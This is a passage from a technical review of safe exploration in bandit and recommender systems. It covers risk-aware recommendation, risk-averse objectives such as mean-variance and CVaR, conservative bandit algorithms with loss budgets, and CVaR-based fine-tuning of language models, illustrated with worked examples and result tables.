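Two related tests, each with 3,500 users over 28 days, have the same limitation. In a search app, Bouneffouf found an average of 0.82 clicks per request with the full three-part risk score, 0.74 with similarity alone and 0.52 with no exploration. In the other test, Bouneffouf used the situation's risk to decide how strongly to favour documents the user had not clicked for a long time. Adjusting this weight to the situation gave 0.65 clicks per recommendation, against 0.62 with a fixed weight of 0.5. This comparison comes closest to isolating the value of the risk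 score, but the gain of about 6 per cent might be smaller against a better-chosen fixed weight.

Results for critical situations were not reported separately in any of the three online tests, and users were not asked whether the app had disturbed them. Asking users a short question after a meeting, or counting the suggestions they dismissed during it, would have measured the stated aim more directly.

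### How good is the risk score?

R-UCB can only protect users in situations it identifies as delicate. A low click rate is one of the three things that raise the risk score, so Bouneffouf's finding that users clicked very little in high-risk situations is partly circular. How circular it is depends on the weight of the click estimate in that score.

Few clicks could also mean that the recommendations are bad. Suppose the app has never found useful documents for mornings in the office. Users ignore its suggestions, the click rate falls, the risk score rises, and the system explores less in the situations where it most needs to find something better. The minimum epsilon of 0.1 reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The system can also explore too much, because a high click rate lowers the risk score even if users are clicking on things that upset them.

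Data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, suggest that engagement is a weak guide to what people find unwanted. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) examined a month of viewing by 7,601 users who had each flagged at least one video with the "Do not recommend" or "Report" button. The share of a video that people watched had the same distribution for flagged videos as for the rest. The researchers suggest that very short viewing could be an early warning of unwanted content. However, users did not watch the video at all in 21 per cent of cases, while more than 95 per cent of users flagged fewer than one video in a hundred. Most skipped videos were therefore never flagged, although some users may not have bothered because flagging takes several taps.

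The similarity estimate also has errors. To choose the threshold $B$, Bouneffouf manually grouped a random sample of 891 situations and compared these groups with the algorithm's. The best threshold, 0.7, had an accuracy of 0.769, so nearly a quarter of the results were wrong. Bouneffouf notes that treating an ordinary situation as critical is tolerable, but treating a critical one as ordinary may do harm. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it doesn't show how many critical situations the system would miss.

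The expert's judgement could make up for some of this, but in the 2013 study the expert was a commercial manager. The critical situations included any time with a client, afternoons with a manager, and mornings at the company. This list may reflect what matters to the business better than what would upset the employee. A person who has just had bad news at home would probably get a moderate risk score, because the system records only place, time and who the user is with. In the 2014 version, the system averages its new risk scores into the stored ones after each round, so the expert's initial judgements can lose influence as click data accumulate.

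Bouneffouf also mentions the simpler precaution of making fewer recommendations in risky situations. Bouneffouf's reason is that users rarely click then, but the advice also makes sense as protection. A system that shows nothing during a meeting can't distract the user, and it can go on learning at other times.

### Choosing the item as well as the moment

The term "risk-aware recommender" now also covers systems that attach the risk to each item. Dunkel, Hermoso and Ilarri, in *Playing It Safe*, designed one for "smart spaces", buildings where the system takes account of how people move and how full each room is. Their case study is the risk of catching a virus in the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The system combines a contagion model with a score for how well each suggestion fits the visitor's interests. In simulations, it significantly reduced visitors' exposure while keeping the suggestions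 acceptably relevant.

Infection is a hazard from outside the recommender, so the system can estimate the danger of a room without sending anyone there. This makes the problem easier than Bouneffouf's, where the danger is that the suggestion itself is unwelcome. But the museum system can also rank the most crowded room lower or rule it out with a risk threshold, which R-UCB doesn't do. In a crowded museum, R-UCB would make fewer random suggestions, though each could still send the visitor to the most crowded room.

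De Toni and colleagues screen items for the risk of being unwanted. Their method removes every item whose score falls below a threshold $\lambda$ and fills the gaps with items that the user has already seen and not flagged. To choose the threshold, the operator sets aside $n$ calibration examples with known flags, computes the average share of flagged items $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ at each threshold, and takes the lowest threshold for which

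$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected share of unwanted items is then at most $\alpha$ for any scoring model, provided that new users resemble those in the calibration set and that raising the threshold never increases the share of flagged items. For example, with 999 calibration examples and a limit of 2 per cent, the observed share must be no higher than about 1.9 per cent.

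This guarantee is an average over users, so some people can still see many more unwanted items than the limit suggests. It also ignores the user's situation, and a video that someone enjoys at home may be very unwelcome at work. An operator could combine the two approaches by setting a stricter limit for delicate situations, with separate calibration data for each kind of situation. That could take a lot of data. To guarantee a limit of one unwanted item in a thousand during client meetings, the formula would require at least 999 calibration examples from such meetings, even if none of them contained a flagged item.

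## Does a risk-averse objective make exploration safe?

R-UCB changes how often a system explores, but its goal is still the highest click rate. Risk-averse objectives change the goal to account for bad outcomes as well as the average. People often choose this way. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the example of someone who takes a slightly slower but more predictable route to an important meeting. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists risk-sensitive goals among the possible remedies for dangerous exploration.

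A risk-averse objective usually leads a system to settle on safer actions. It does not remove the problem García and Fernández identified, that a system learning only from its own trials has to encounter a danger before it can recognise it.

### Two ways to score a risky action

Suppose a health app picks an exercise plan for each new user and scores the result. Action A, a gentle plan, always scores 0.5. Action B, a strenuous one, scores 1 for 95 per cent of users but injures the other 5 per cent and scores −5 for them. B's average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.70, so an ordinary bandit algorithm will learn to give B to nearly everyone.

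Mean-variance, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952 for choosing investments, is the variance of an action's outcomes minus a multiple of their average:

$$MV = \sigma^2 - \rho\,\mu.$$

A lower mean-variance is better. The parameter $\rho$ is the tolerance for risk. When $\rho = 0$, only the variance counts, and as $\rho$ grows, the ranking approaches a ranking by average. B's variance is 1.71, so with $\rho = 1$ its mean-variance is 1.01, compared with −0.5 for A. A ranks better than B until $\rho$ exceeds 8.55.

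Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a stated worst fraction of cases. At the 5 per cent level, B's CVaR is −5, because its worst 5 per cent of cases are exactly the injured users. At the 10 per cent level it is −2, because half of those users are injured. B's CVaR exceeds A's only when the fraction is above 60 per cent of users, and at 100 per cent CVaR is the average over all users.

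| Measure | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean-variance, $\rho = 1$ (lower is better) | −0.5 | 1.01 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5 per cent (higher is better) | 0.5 | −5 | A |

The two risk measures can rank plans differently. Suppose a third plan scores 0.5 for nine users in ten and 5 for the rest. It is never worse than A, but its mean-variance is 0.87, far worse than A's, because variance counts unusually high scores as risk. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) brought mean-variance into the bandit problem, acknowledged this fault and suggested CVaR as one alternative.

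CVaR does not have that fault, but it needs more data because only the worst outcomes count towards it. In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit*, Rivera Cardoso and Xu (2018) proved an upper bound on the error of a CVaR estimate. By their formula, estimating CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes takes about four times as many trials as for the worst 10 per cent, at the same accuracy.

Both measures also depend on what the app records. If it logs an injured user as someone who only missed their sessions, with a score of 0 instead of −5, B's mean-variance becomes −0.90 and B ranks above A. CVaR still ranks A above B at the 5 per cent level, but it ranks B above A at 30 per cent.

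### Why a risk-averse learner still tries dangerous actions

The app does not know any of these figures when it starts. Sani and colleagues' main algorithm, MV-LCB, estimates each action's mean-variance from the trials so far and subtracts an uncertainty term. For an action tried $s$ times, the result is

$$\widehat{MV} - (5 + \rho)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2s}},$$

where $\delta$ sets the level of confidence and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm plays the action with the lowest result.

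The mean-variance lower confidence bound rule favours exploration, although its name sounds cautious and the learner's goal is to avoid risk. A low mean-variance is good, so subtracting the uncertainty term makes an unfamiliar action look better than its record. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2014) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety* that the rule is optimistic about untried actions, like the upper confidence bound rule.

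Early results can make this worse. After ten users have tried B, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them has been injured. If none has, B looks like a plan that always scores 1, with a mean-variance of −1, and it beats A on every measure in the table. The app needs 59 trials of B for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one injury, and on average about three people are injured in those trials. If B injured one user in a thousand, the app would need 2,995 trials. Changing the objective can't help here, because until the first injury the data contain nothing for a risk measure to penalise.

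Even a strict limit on risk may not make exploratory trials safe. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) extended the approach to other combinations of average and variance, including a rule that picks the action with the highest average among those whose variance is below a threshold. The algorithm for this rule applies the limit only after it has played every action, including those above the threshold, enough times to tell which side of the threshold each is on. Halving an action's distance from the threshold can roughly quadruple the trials needed to classify it.

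MV-LCB's formula allows a rough estimate of the number of injuries. With the exercise scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ set as Sani and colleagues recommend, a run planned for 10,000 users gives B to about 4,100 of them and injures about 200. A run planned for a million users gives B to less than 10 per cent of them but still injures about 4,800. The constants in the formula come from the proof and are conservative. An operator could shrink the uncertainty term and give B to far fewer people, but the proof would no longer apply.

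### Stopping early or staying pessimistic

Sani and colleagues' second algorithm, ExpExp, is a version of Explore-First. It tries each action equally often for a fixed period, then keeps to the one with the best estimated mean-variance. With $K$ actions and $n$ rounds, the recommended trial period is $K(n/14)^{2/3}$ rounds. For two exercise plans and 10,000 users, that means 80 trials of each plan and about four injuries. But in about one run in 60, nobody is injured during the trial period. The app then gives B to all remaining users, and about 490 of them are injured.

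Galichet and colleagues' MaRaB uses CVaR and a pessimistic rule. It plays the action with the highest value of

$$\widehat{CVaR}_i - C\sqrt{\frac{\ln\lceil t\alpha\rceil}{n_{i,\alpha}}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the worst fraction of interest, $t$ the current round, $n_{i,\alpha}$ the number of outcomes of action $i$ that fall in that fraction (rounded up), and $C$ a constant. A high CVaR is good, so here the subtraction really does count against unfamiliar actions. If two actions have the same estimated CVaR, MaRaB chooses the one it has tried more often.

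MaRaB nevertheless explores a little at first. While an action has few trials, its estimated CVaR is the lowest outcome seen so far, which can fall but not rise with more trials. The estimate for a frequently chosen action therefore tends to drop below another action's, and MaRaB then switches to that action.

In the exercise app, with $\alpha$ at 5 per cent and a very small $C$, MaRaB switches to B as soon as one user does well on it, because B's lowest score so far is 1 and A's is 0.5. It then keeps assigning B to users until one is injured, on average the twentieth person to try it. The injury lowers B's score below A's, and MaRaB stops using B.

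| Rule | Expected injuries, 10,000 users | Expected injuries, 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Always B, the plan with the best average | 500 | 50,000 |
| MV-LCB | about 200 | about 4,800 |
| ExpExp | about 12 | about 86 |
| MaRaB | about 1 | about 1 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 |

MaRaB does very well in this example, but its pessimism can make it abandon a good action. Suppose a plan scores 0.4 for one user in 20 and 0.9 for the rest. The average of its worst 20 per cent of scores is 0.775, well above A's 0.5. But with $\alpha$ at 20 per cent, MaRaB permanently ranks the plan below A if any of the first five trials scores 0.4, which happens in about 23 per cent of runs. Galichet and colleagues acknowledge that MaRaB may never return to an action that starts badly.

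Their regret guarantee covers only MIN, a limiting case of MaRaB that plays the action whose lowest outcome so far is highest. The proof assumes that the action with the best average also has the best worst case. In the exercise app, B has the best average and A the best worst case, so the guarantee doesn't apply. This restriction is serious because a risk-averse objective matters most when the safest action differs from the one with the best average.

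Galichet and colleagues compared the algorithms on 1,000 artificial problems with 20 actions each, and on a simplified battery-management problem with uncertain energy demand. A well-tuned upper confidence bound rule, which ignores risk, had the lowest ordinary regret. MaRaB had slightly more regret and did a little better on the worst outcomes in the battery problem. It had less regret than ExpExp in about 70 per cent of the artificial problems, but its worst cases were worse than ExpExp's.

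MV-LCB had the highest regret of the algorithms tested. In the battery problem it was also the worst at avoiding low rewards, so combining a risk-averse objective with optimistic exploration led to more bad outcomes than a rule that ignored risk. The artificial runs lasted only 2,000 or 4,000 rounds, which favours algorithms that explore little. But short runs are still relevant to live systems, because early users are exposed to the algorithm before its long-run guarantees take effect.

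### The risk of one action and the risk of the whole run

Switching between actions can also count against MV-LCB and ExpExp, because Sani and colleagues judge an algorithm by the mean-variance of all the rewards it collects in a run, including variation caused by switching. Suppose one action always gives 0, another always gives 1, and the learner cares only about variance. Neither action's reward varies, but alternating between them produces the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which has a variance of 0.25. Sani and colleagues call this added variation "exploration risk".

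A rule that picks one of these actions at random and sticks to it has no exploration risk. But half of its runs give every user 0 and the other half give every user 1. Rewards can therefore be steady within a run without being predictable beforehand.

The term "exploration risk" can also make exploration look safer than it is. If the exercise app gives B to a tenth of its users and A to the rest, the variance of all the scores is about 0.175. Nearly all of that comes from B's own outcomes, and mixing the two plans adds only 0.0036 because their averages are close. Exploration risk in the technical sense is this small addition, even though exploration causes the injuries.

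Rivera Cardoso and Xu make the same distinction for CVaR. One of their measures averages the CVaR of each action chosen, and the other takes the CVaR of the losses that occurred over the whole run. Their motivating example is a new drug whose best dose for the average patient severely harms 5 per cent of patients. Zimin and colleagues count only the risk of the chosen actions, because a measure of the whole run can penalise a learner for switching between two equally good actions.

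A learner can even score better on the whole-run measure by choosing the action with the worse mean-variance. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, give an example with two rounds and two actions that the learner already fully knows. The best strategy they describe starts with the action that has the better mean-variance but switches to the other if the first reward is high, because the other action's reward is then likely to be closer to the first.

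The whole-run measure makes sense for an investor who receives both rewards and dislikes fluctuation, or for a single user who returns many times. It makes much less sense for two patients, since the second gains nothing from having a result like the first one's. When each round involves a different person, the risk of the chosen action is closer to what matters to that person.

### How many trials are unavoidable?

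Vakili and Zhao also proved lower bounds on regret when the goal is the mean-variance of the whole run. If the actions are fixed as the number of rounds $T$ grows, regret must grow at least as fast as $\log T$, the same bound as in the ordinary bandit problem, which ignores risk. If the actions can be the worst possible for each $T$, the bound is $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ in the ordinary problem.

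| Setting | Ordinary bandit problem | Mean-variance of the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions, growing $T$ | $\log T$ | $\log T$ |
| Worst possible actions for each $T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |

Near ties make the worst case harder. In the ordinary problem, two actions that are difficult to tell apart have almost the same average, so confusing them adds little regret. But two actions can have almost the same mean-variance and very different averages, as with the actions that always give 0 and always give 1. A learner that keeps switching between them to compare them adds variance to the run. MV-LCB achieves the $\log T$ rate on fixed problems, but in the worst case its average regret per round never shrinks. A version of ExpExp achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate because it stops switching.

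For the people exposed, the number of trials matters more than the regret. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) gives a version of Lai and Robbins's minimum number of trials for a wide class of risk measures, including CVaR and mean-variance. Like the original, this minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds and applies to any "consistent" algorithm, roughly one that does well in the long run whatever the actions are like.

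The number of trials needed to rule out an action grows faster with the number of users when the action is harder to tell from one that would be good enough. In the exercise app, with CVaR at 5 per cent, B would be as good as A if it injured only one user in 240. Ruling this out takes about $12.6 \ln n$ trials of B in the long run, where $n$ is the number of users, or roughly 116 trials for 10,000 users and 174 for a million. About one trial in 20 injures somebody, so about six people are injured in the first case and nine in the second.

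Chang proved that a form of Thompson sampling achieves this minimum if outcomes are spread fairly smoothly, which excludes B, whose outcomes are concentrated on a few values. An algorithm can waste fewer trials than MV-LCB, but it can't go below the minimum in the long run and remain consistent. MaRaB uses B only about 20 times because it isn't consistent. A system that is guaranteed to find the best action in every possible case must therefore keep trying B on people, though less and less often.

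### What a risk-averse objective does achieve

The strongest argument for these methods is that they protect the users who come after the trials. An app that maximises the average injures 5 per cent of its users for as long as it runs. Across a million users, even MV-LCB cuts injuries by about 90 per cent, and ExpExp cuts them by more than 99 per cent. A system that will run for years may do far more harm through a bad final choice than through its early trials.

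A farming simulation illustrates both this benefit and its dependence on how the system explores. *Towards an efficient and risk aware strategy for guiding farmers* (Gautron, Baudry and colleagues, 2022) modelled 500 maize farmers in southern Mali over 20 years. Each year, 250 to 350 of them volunteered to try one of ten ways of applying nitrogen fertiliser. The study scored each harvest by the extra grain compared with an unfertilised field, minus 15 kilograms for every kilogram of nitrogen used. The goal was to maximise the average score across the worst 30 per cent of cases.

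Their bandit algorithm, BCB, uses a variant of Thompson sampling. It repeatedly reweights each practice's past results at random, calculates the CVaR of the reweighted results and recommends the practice with the highest CVaR. The alternatives tested all ten practices equally for three or five years and then recommended the best one.

| Strategy | Average score in the worst 30 per cent of cases, by year 4 (kg/ha) | Average regret per farmer after 20 years (kg/ha) |
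|---|---|---|
| BCB | 318 | 2,400 |
| Three years of equal testing | 168 | 3,385 |
| Five years of equal testing | 74 | 3,701 |

All three strategies used CVaR to choose a practice, so the differences between them come from how they explored, not from the objective. The study did not include a bandit algorithm that maximised the average, so it doesn't show how much of BCB's success was due to risk aversion. The simulation also left out pests, diseases and weeds.

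Unusually for this literature, BCB gives the most promising practices first to the farmers who have had the worst results so far, among those with the same type of soil. This spreads the burden of exploration more fairly, and few farmers built up large losses. But BCB's starting estimates for new practices are still optimistic, because it gives each one an imaginary first result of 4,000 kilograms per hectare, the assumed maximum.

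García and Fernández suggest combining a risk-averse objective with a teacher whom the learner can ask for help from its first steps. In the exercise app, a physiotherapist could review B before anyone tried it. This could prevent the first injury, which the bandit algorithms above can prevent only by luck.

With language models, early mistakes need not reach users. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback: the model writes answers, and an automatic scorer trained on people's preferences rewards the better ones. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a version of this training that uses CVaR, which concentrates on the worst answers. A limit on average harmfulness would let many harmless answers make up for a few toxic ones. Training begins with all the answers, so that the model learns both to write well and to avoid toxicity.

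*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train versions of a small model with 70 million parameters. One version focused on the worst 10 per cent of its answers and another on the worst 90 per cent, which is close to ordinary training.

| Test | Part of the answers measured | Trained on worst 10 per cent | Trained on worst 90 per cent |
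|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Worst 20 per cent | 0.105 | 0.292 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | Worst 80 per cent | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Positive film reviews (higher is better) | Worst 20 per cent | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews (higher is better) | Worst 80 per cent | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The cautious version was much less toxic in its worst fifth of answers, and the rest did not appear to get worse. In the film review test, its lowest scores were higher, but it did slightly worse over the broader range. That small drop could be chance, since these scores varied a lot between the five training runs.

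Liu and colleagues also built a single model that takes the level of caution as an input. It scored 0.105 on toxicity, the same as the cautious version. An operator could use a strict setting for medical advice and a looser one for fiction without training two models. The main results rely on automatic scorers. A second language model used as a judge broadly agreed with them, but no people rated the answers. If an answer harms a reader in a way the scorer misses, it is not counted among the worst cases, so training does not target it.

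During this training, the model's toxic answers went to a scorer, not to users. If a chatbot used the same objective while learning from live conversations, users would see any toxic answers it wrote.

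## Can total losses be kept close to those of the existing system?

A risk-averse objective mostly changes which action a system settles on, but users are still exposed to the trials it needs to learn. Conservative bandits limit losses during learning. The operator has a default action, such as the current version of a web page, and lets the system experiment only while its total reward stays close to what the default alone would have produced.

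*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, that earns a little from every click on its website. The manager suspects that other page designs would earn more, but Zonlex needs cash, so its revenue can never be more than 10 per cent below what the present page would have brought in. The limit has to apply from the start because the company could run out of money in the first month, even with a method that would have low regret after five years.

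The algorithms can meet this limit with high probability, and over a long run they learn almost as well as ordinary ones. But the limit applies to the operator's total, so a system can meet it while some users do very badly.

### How the budget works

Let $\mu_0$ be the default's average reward, $\mu(a_s)$ the average reward of the action the system takes at round $s$, and $\alpha$ the share of the default's reward that the operator is willing to lose. The constraint is

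$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \quad \text{for every round } t.$$

The exploration budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never be negative. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and half of all visitors click on the default page, so $\mu_0 = 0.5$. The right side then rises by 0.45 each round. Showing the default page adds 0.05 to the budget, showing a page that nobody clicks on subtracts 0.45, and showing a page that 60% of visitors click on adds 0.15.

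The system doesn't know the averages of the alternatives, so it can't compute the true budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. At each round it takes four steps:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound for each alternative's average reward. The lower bound is never less than 0. For the default, both bounds equal $\mu_0$, which the operator knows from experience.
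2. It finds the action with the highest upper bound, which is the one that ordinary UCB would take.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all the actions taken so far and of this one, and subtracts $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.
4. If the result is 0 or more, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

The algorithm therefore uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try, then checks with pessimistic ones whether the trial would keep total losses within the allowed limit. At first it has no data on the alternatives, so their lower bounds are 0.

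| Round | Default rounds so far | Pessimistic total if it tries an alternative | Required total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Default |
| 9 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.05 | Default |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Trial |
| 11 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.95 | Default |
| 20 | 18 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Trial |

Nine default rounds must come before the first trial, and after that about one round in ten can be a trial while the lower bounds stay at 0. Suppose there are four alternatives, one with an average reward of 0.6 and three with 0.4. With the tighter of the paper's two confidence formulas and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the best alternative needs 48 trials before its lower bound rises above 0. At one trial in ten, that takes roughly 1,300 rounds. The total reward over this period is only about 0.5 per cent below the default's, although the operator would have accepted a 10 per cent loss.

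### What the limit costs

Wu and colleagues proved that, with a probability the operator chooses in advance, Conservative UCB respects the limit at every round and has a regret of at most the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, $K$ the number of alternatives and $L$ a logarithmic term that grows very slowly with $n$. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the limit. In the example, $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 20. If the operator accepted a loss of only 1 per cent, it would be 200. Since the first term grows much faster with $n$, the price matters less and less in a long run.

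A simpler approach, BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst regret that ordinary UCB is likely to have, then runs UCB without further checks. In the example, a regret of 2,000 clicks would require 40,000 default rounds before the first trial. With this approach, the safety requirement multiplies the regret instead of adding to it.

| Case | Price of the limit, ignoring constants | With $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$ |
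|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Adds $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$ | Adds $20KL$ |
| BudgetFirst | Multiplies regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ | Multiplies it by 20 |
| Similar algorithm, adversarial rewards | Adds $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$ | Adds $400KL^2$ |

"Adversarial" means the theory assumes nothing about how the alternatives' rewards arise, so they may change in the way that hurts the learner most. Wu and colleagues left open whether the larger loss in this case is unavoidable or comes from a weakness in their algorithm or proof.

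For ordinary random rewards, they proved that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, there is a set of average rewards for which its regret is at least of the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}$, whichever is larger. Conservative UCB exceeds this lower bound by at most a logarithmic factor. The bound holds even if the system has to meet the limit only in the last round.

Their simulation used the averages above (0.5 for the default, 0.6 for one alternative and 0.4 for the other three), and each data point was an average of about 4,000 runs. With a permitted loss of 10 per cent, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB, and it did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the default's average. Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm designed to meet the limit only at the end, had much lower regret but broke the limit in the early rounds. This was a mild test of safety,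 because even the worst actions lose only 0.1 clicks per showing compared with the default.

### Making the algorithm less cautious

Most of the extra regret seems to come from the pessimistic estimate of the budget, not from the limit itself. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a hypothetical version of Conservative UCB that knows the true budget. Its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's, while the real version's was much higher.

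They then made two changes. Their algorithm estimates past reward from the rewards it has received, minus a margin for chance, instead of adding up a lower bound for every past action. And if UCB's choice could push the total loss past the permitted limit, it looks for another promising action that would stay within the limit before returning to the default. They tested the changes on 70 artificial problems, each with ten actions, a million rounds and a permitted loss of 5 per cent. On every problem, the new algorithm's regret was more than 51 per cent below Conservative UCB's.

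Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the limit, because a manager may check the results only every few days. Before each trial, the system works out whether it could still meet the limit at the next check by playing only the default afterwards. With a check every 1,000 rounds, the system in the example could begin with 100 trials in a row. If none of them earned a click, 900 default rounds would still bring the total to 450, which is 90 per cent of the default's 500. If the checks are far enough apart, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound.

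In the worst case, both versions allow 100 trials per 1,000 rounds, but the timing of those trials affects safety. If a new page harms users and the first complaint arrives after 100 rounds, the version that checks every round will have exposed about ten users by then, while the version with intervals may have exposed 100.

### Different users and uncertain defaults

These examples treat all visitors alike. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, allowed the best action to depend on the user. They assumed that the average reward is a weighted sum of known features of the user and the action, with weights the system must learn. Their algorithm, CLUCB, keeps the set of weights that are plausible given the data. It finds the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then calculates the total reward under the least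 favourable ones, and takes the action only if that total meets the limit.

CLUCB returns to the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the extra loss from obeying the limit does not grow with time. This result assumes that the default's average reward never falls below some minimum. The bound on the extra loss rises steeply as that minimum approaches zero, so a default that fails almost completely for one kind of user weakens the bound for the whole system. In simulations with 100 actions, CLUCB never broke the limit in the first 1,000 rounds, while ordinary linear UCB broke it in a significant share of them, especially when the permitted loss was small.

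*Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended the approach to rewards that aren't weighted sums, including ones that a neural network predicts. In tests on real-world data, its algorithms outperformed earlier conservative ones and stayed within the limit.

An operator may also be unsure how good the default is. Comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new action with an optimistic estimate of the default can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the default's average is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the new action is identical to the default. With a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the comparison gives 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14, so the new action appears to use up budget. In fact it adds at least 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to the budget, because both actions have the same average.

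*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this error by estimating the difference between the two actions directly. A second change recalculates the whole budget as the estimates improve, so that pessimistic early estimates do not reduce the budget for later trials. The table shows how often each version fell back on the default in a 200-round simulation, depending on the past data it started with.

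| Method | Varied past data | Past data from the default only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Estimate of the difference | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| The same, with a recalculated budget | 0.5% | 12.1% |

The right-hand column probably better represents a company that has only ever run one version of its product. None of the three methods broke the limit in the simulation, but the rewards followed the assumed linear formula exactly and users' tastes never changed. Cheng notes that the study doesn't establish how the method would perform on live traffic.

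### Limiting the loss that actually occurs

The limits so far apply to average rewards. Even if the chosen pages have good enough averages, an unlucky run of visitors can bring in fewer clicks than the limit would imply. The confidence bounds also have a small chance of being wrong. A start-up with debts may find neither risk acceptable.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) therefore puts the limit on the rewards the system actually receives, and guarantees it with certainty. Its algorithm, GenCB, tries an alternative only if the total reward would still be high enough should that trial earn nothing. In the running example, it also begins with nine default rounds. If the trial in round 10 gets no click, GenCB must run nine more default rounds before the next trial, but if it gets a click, GenCB can run two more trials immediately. In experiments,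 GenCB had much lower regret than earlier conservative algorithms because it uses the rewards already received instead of a pessimistic estimate.

This certainty depends on a default that pays a known, constant reward, such as interest on a bank deposit. Du and colleagues note that the default's reward may vary within a known range, as long as the bottom of the range is above zero. A web page doesn't meet this condition, because any particular visitor may not click.

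They also extended the approach to mean-variance, but their guarantee holds only if the average reward is weighted much more heavily than the variance. With a default reward of 0.5 and a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the average must have more than 40 times the weight of the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1, raising the variance from zero to its maximum would then matter less than a drop of 0.01 in the average.

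A percentage limit also lets the total loss keep growing as more visitors arrive. In the example, an operator with a million visitors accepts a loss of up to 50,000 clicks. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves a much tighter guarantee for systems that choose combinations of items, such as a list of recommendations. The expected loss compared with the default grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the rewards.

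The guarantee of Hu and colleagues holds only if the default already uses every item some of the time. They showed that without this condition, protecting the default this strongly can lead to almost linear regret. The condition limits the method's value for safety, because a health app that has never prescribed a strenuous exercise could not use the method to find out whether that exercise is dangerous.

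### When users compare two answers

Chatbots often learn from comparisons, in which a user sees two replies and picks the one they prefer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the limit to this case. It scores each reply by its probability of beating the best one available, so the best reply itself gets the highest possible score, 0.5. The scores of the better reply in each pair, added up over all pairs, must stay above a set fraction of the default's total.

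CLUCB's test doesn't work when users only compare replies, because comparisons reveal the difference between two replies but not how good either one is. Deb and colleagues proved that applying the test unchanged can lead to linear regret. The usual safe choice, showing only the default reply, also fails because a user who sees the same reply twice can only pick at random, so the system learns nothing. Their algorithm therefore pairs the default with the reply it can learn the most from.

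In simulations with a permitted loss of 5 per cent, an ordinary algorithm's total score fell to 84 per cent of the default's and stayed below the 95 per cent limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm's total score never fell below 99 per cent of the default's, but its regret was 1.39 times the ordinary algorithm's.

The limit counts only the better reply in each pair, so any pair that includes the default satisfies it, however bad the other reply is. This is reasonable if the worst outcome is a useless reply, which the user can ignore. But if the other reply recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the user still reads it, and some users will prefer it.

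### Whose losses does the limit cover?

A limit on the total loss protects a user directly when all the rounds belong to that user. Garcelon and colleagues simulated this case in one experiment, using public joke ratings to model a system learning one new user's taste. The permitted loss was 1 per cent compared with a fairly good default joke. Their algorithm had less than half the regret of CLUCB. However, each simulated user rated 100,000 jokes, and few real users give a system that long to make up for its early mistakes.

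Usually, each round involves a different person. Suppose 10,000 people visit the example site, and 9,000 see the default while 1,000 see a page that is useless to them. The expected total is 4,500 clicks, 90 per cent of the default's 5,000, so the system has stayed within the limit. But the 1,000 visitors who saw the useless page bear the entire 10 per cent loss.

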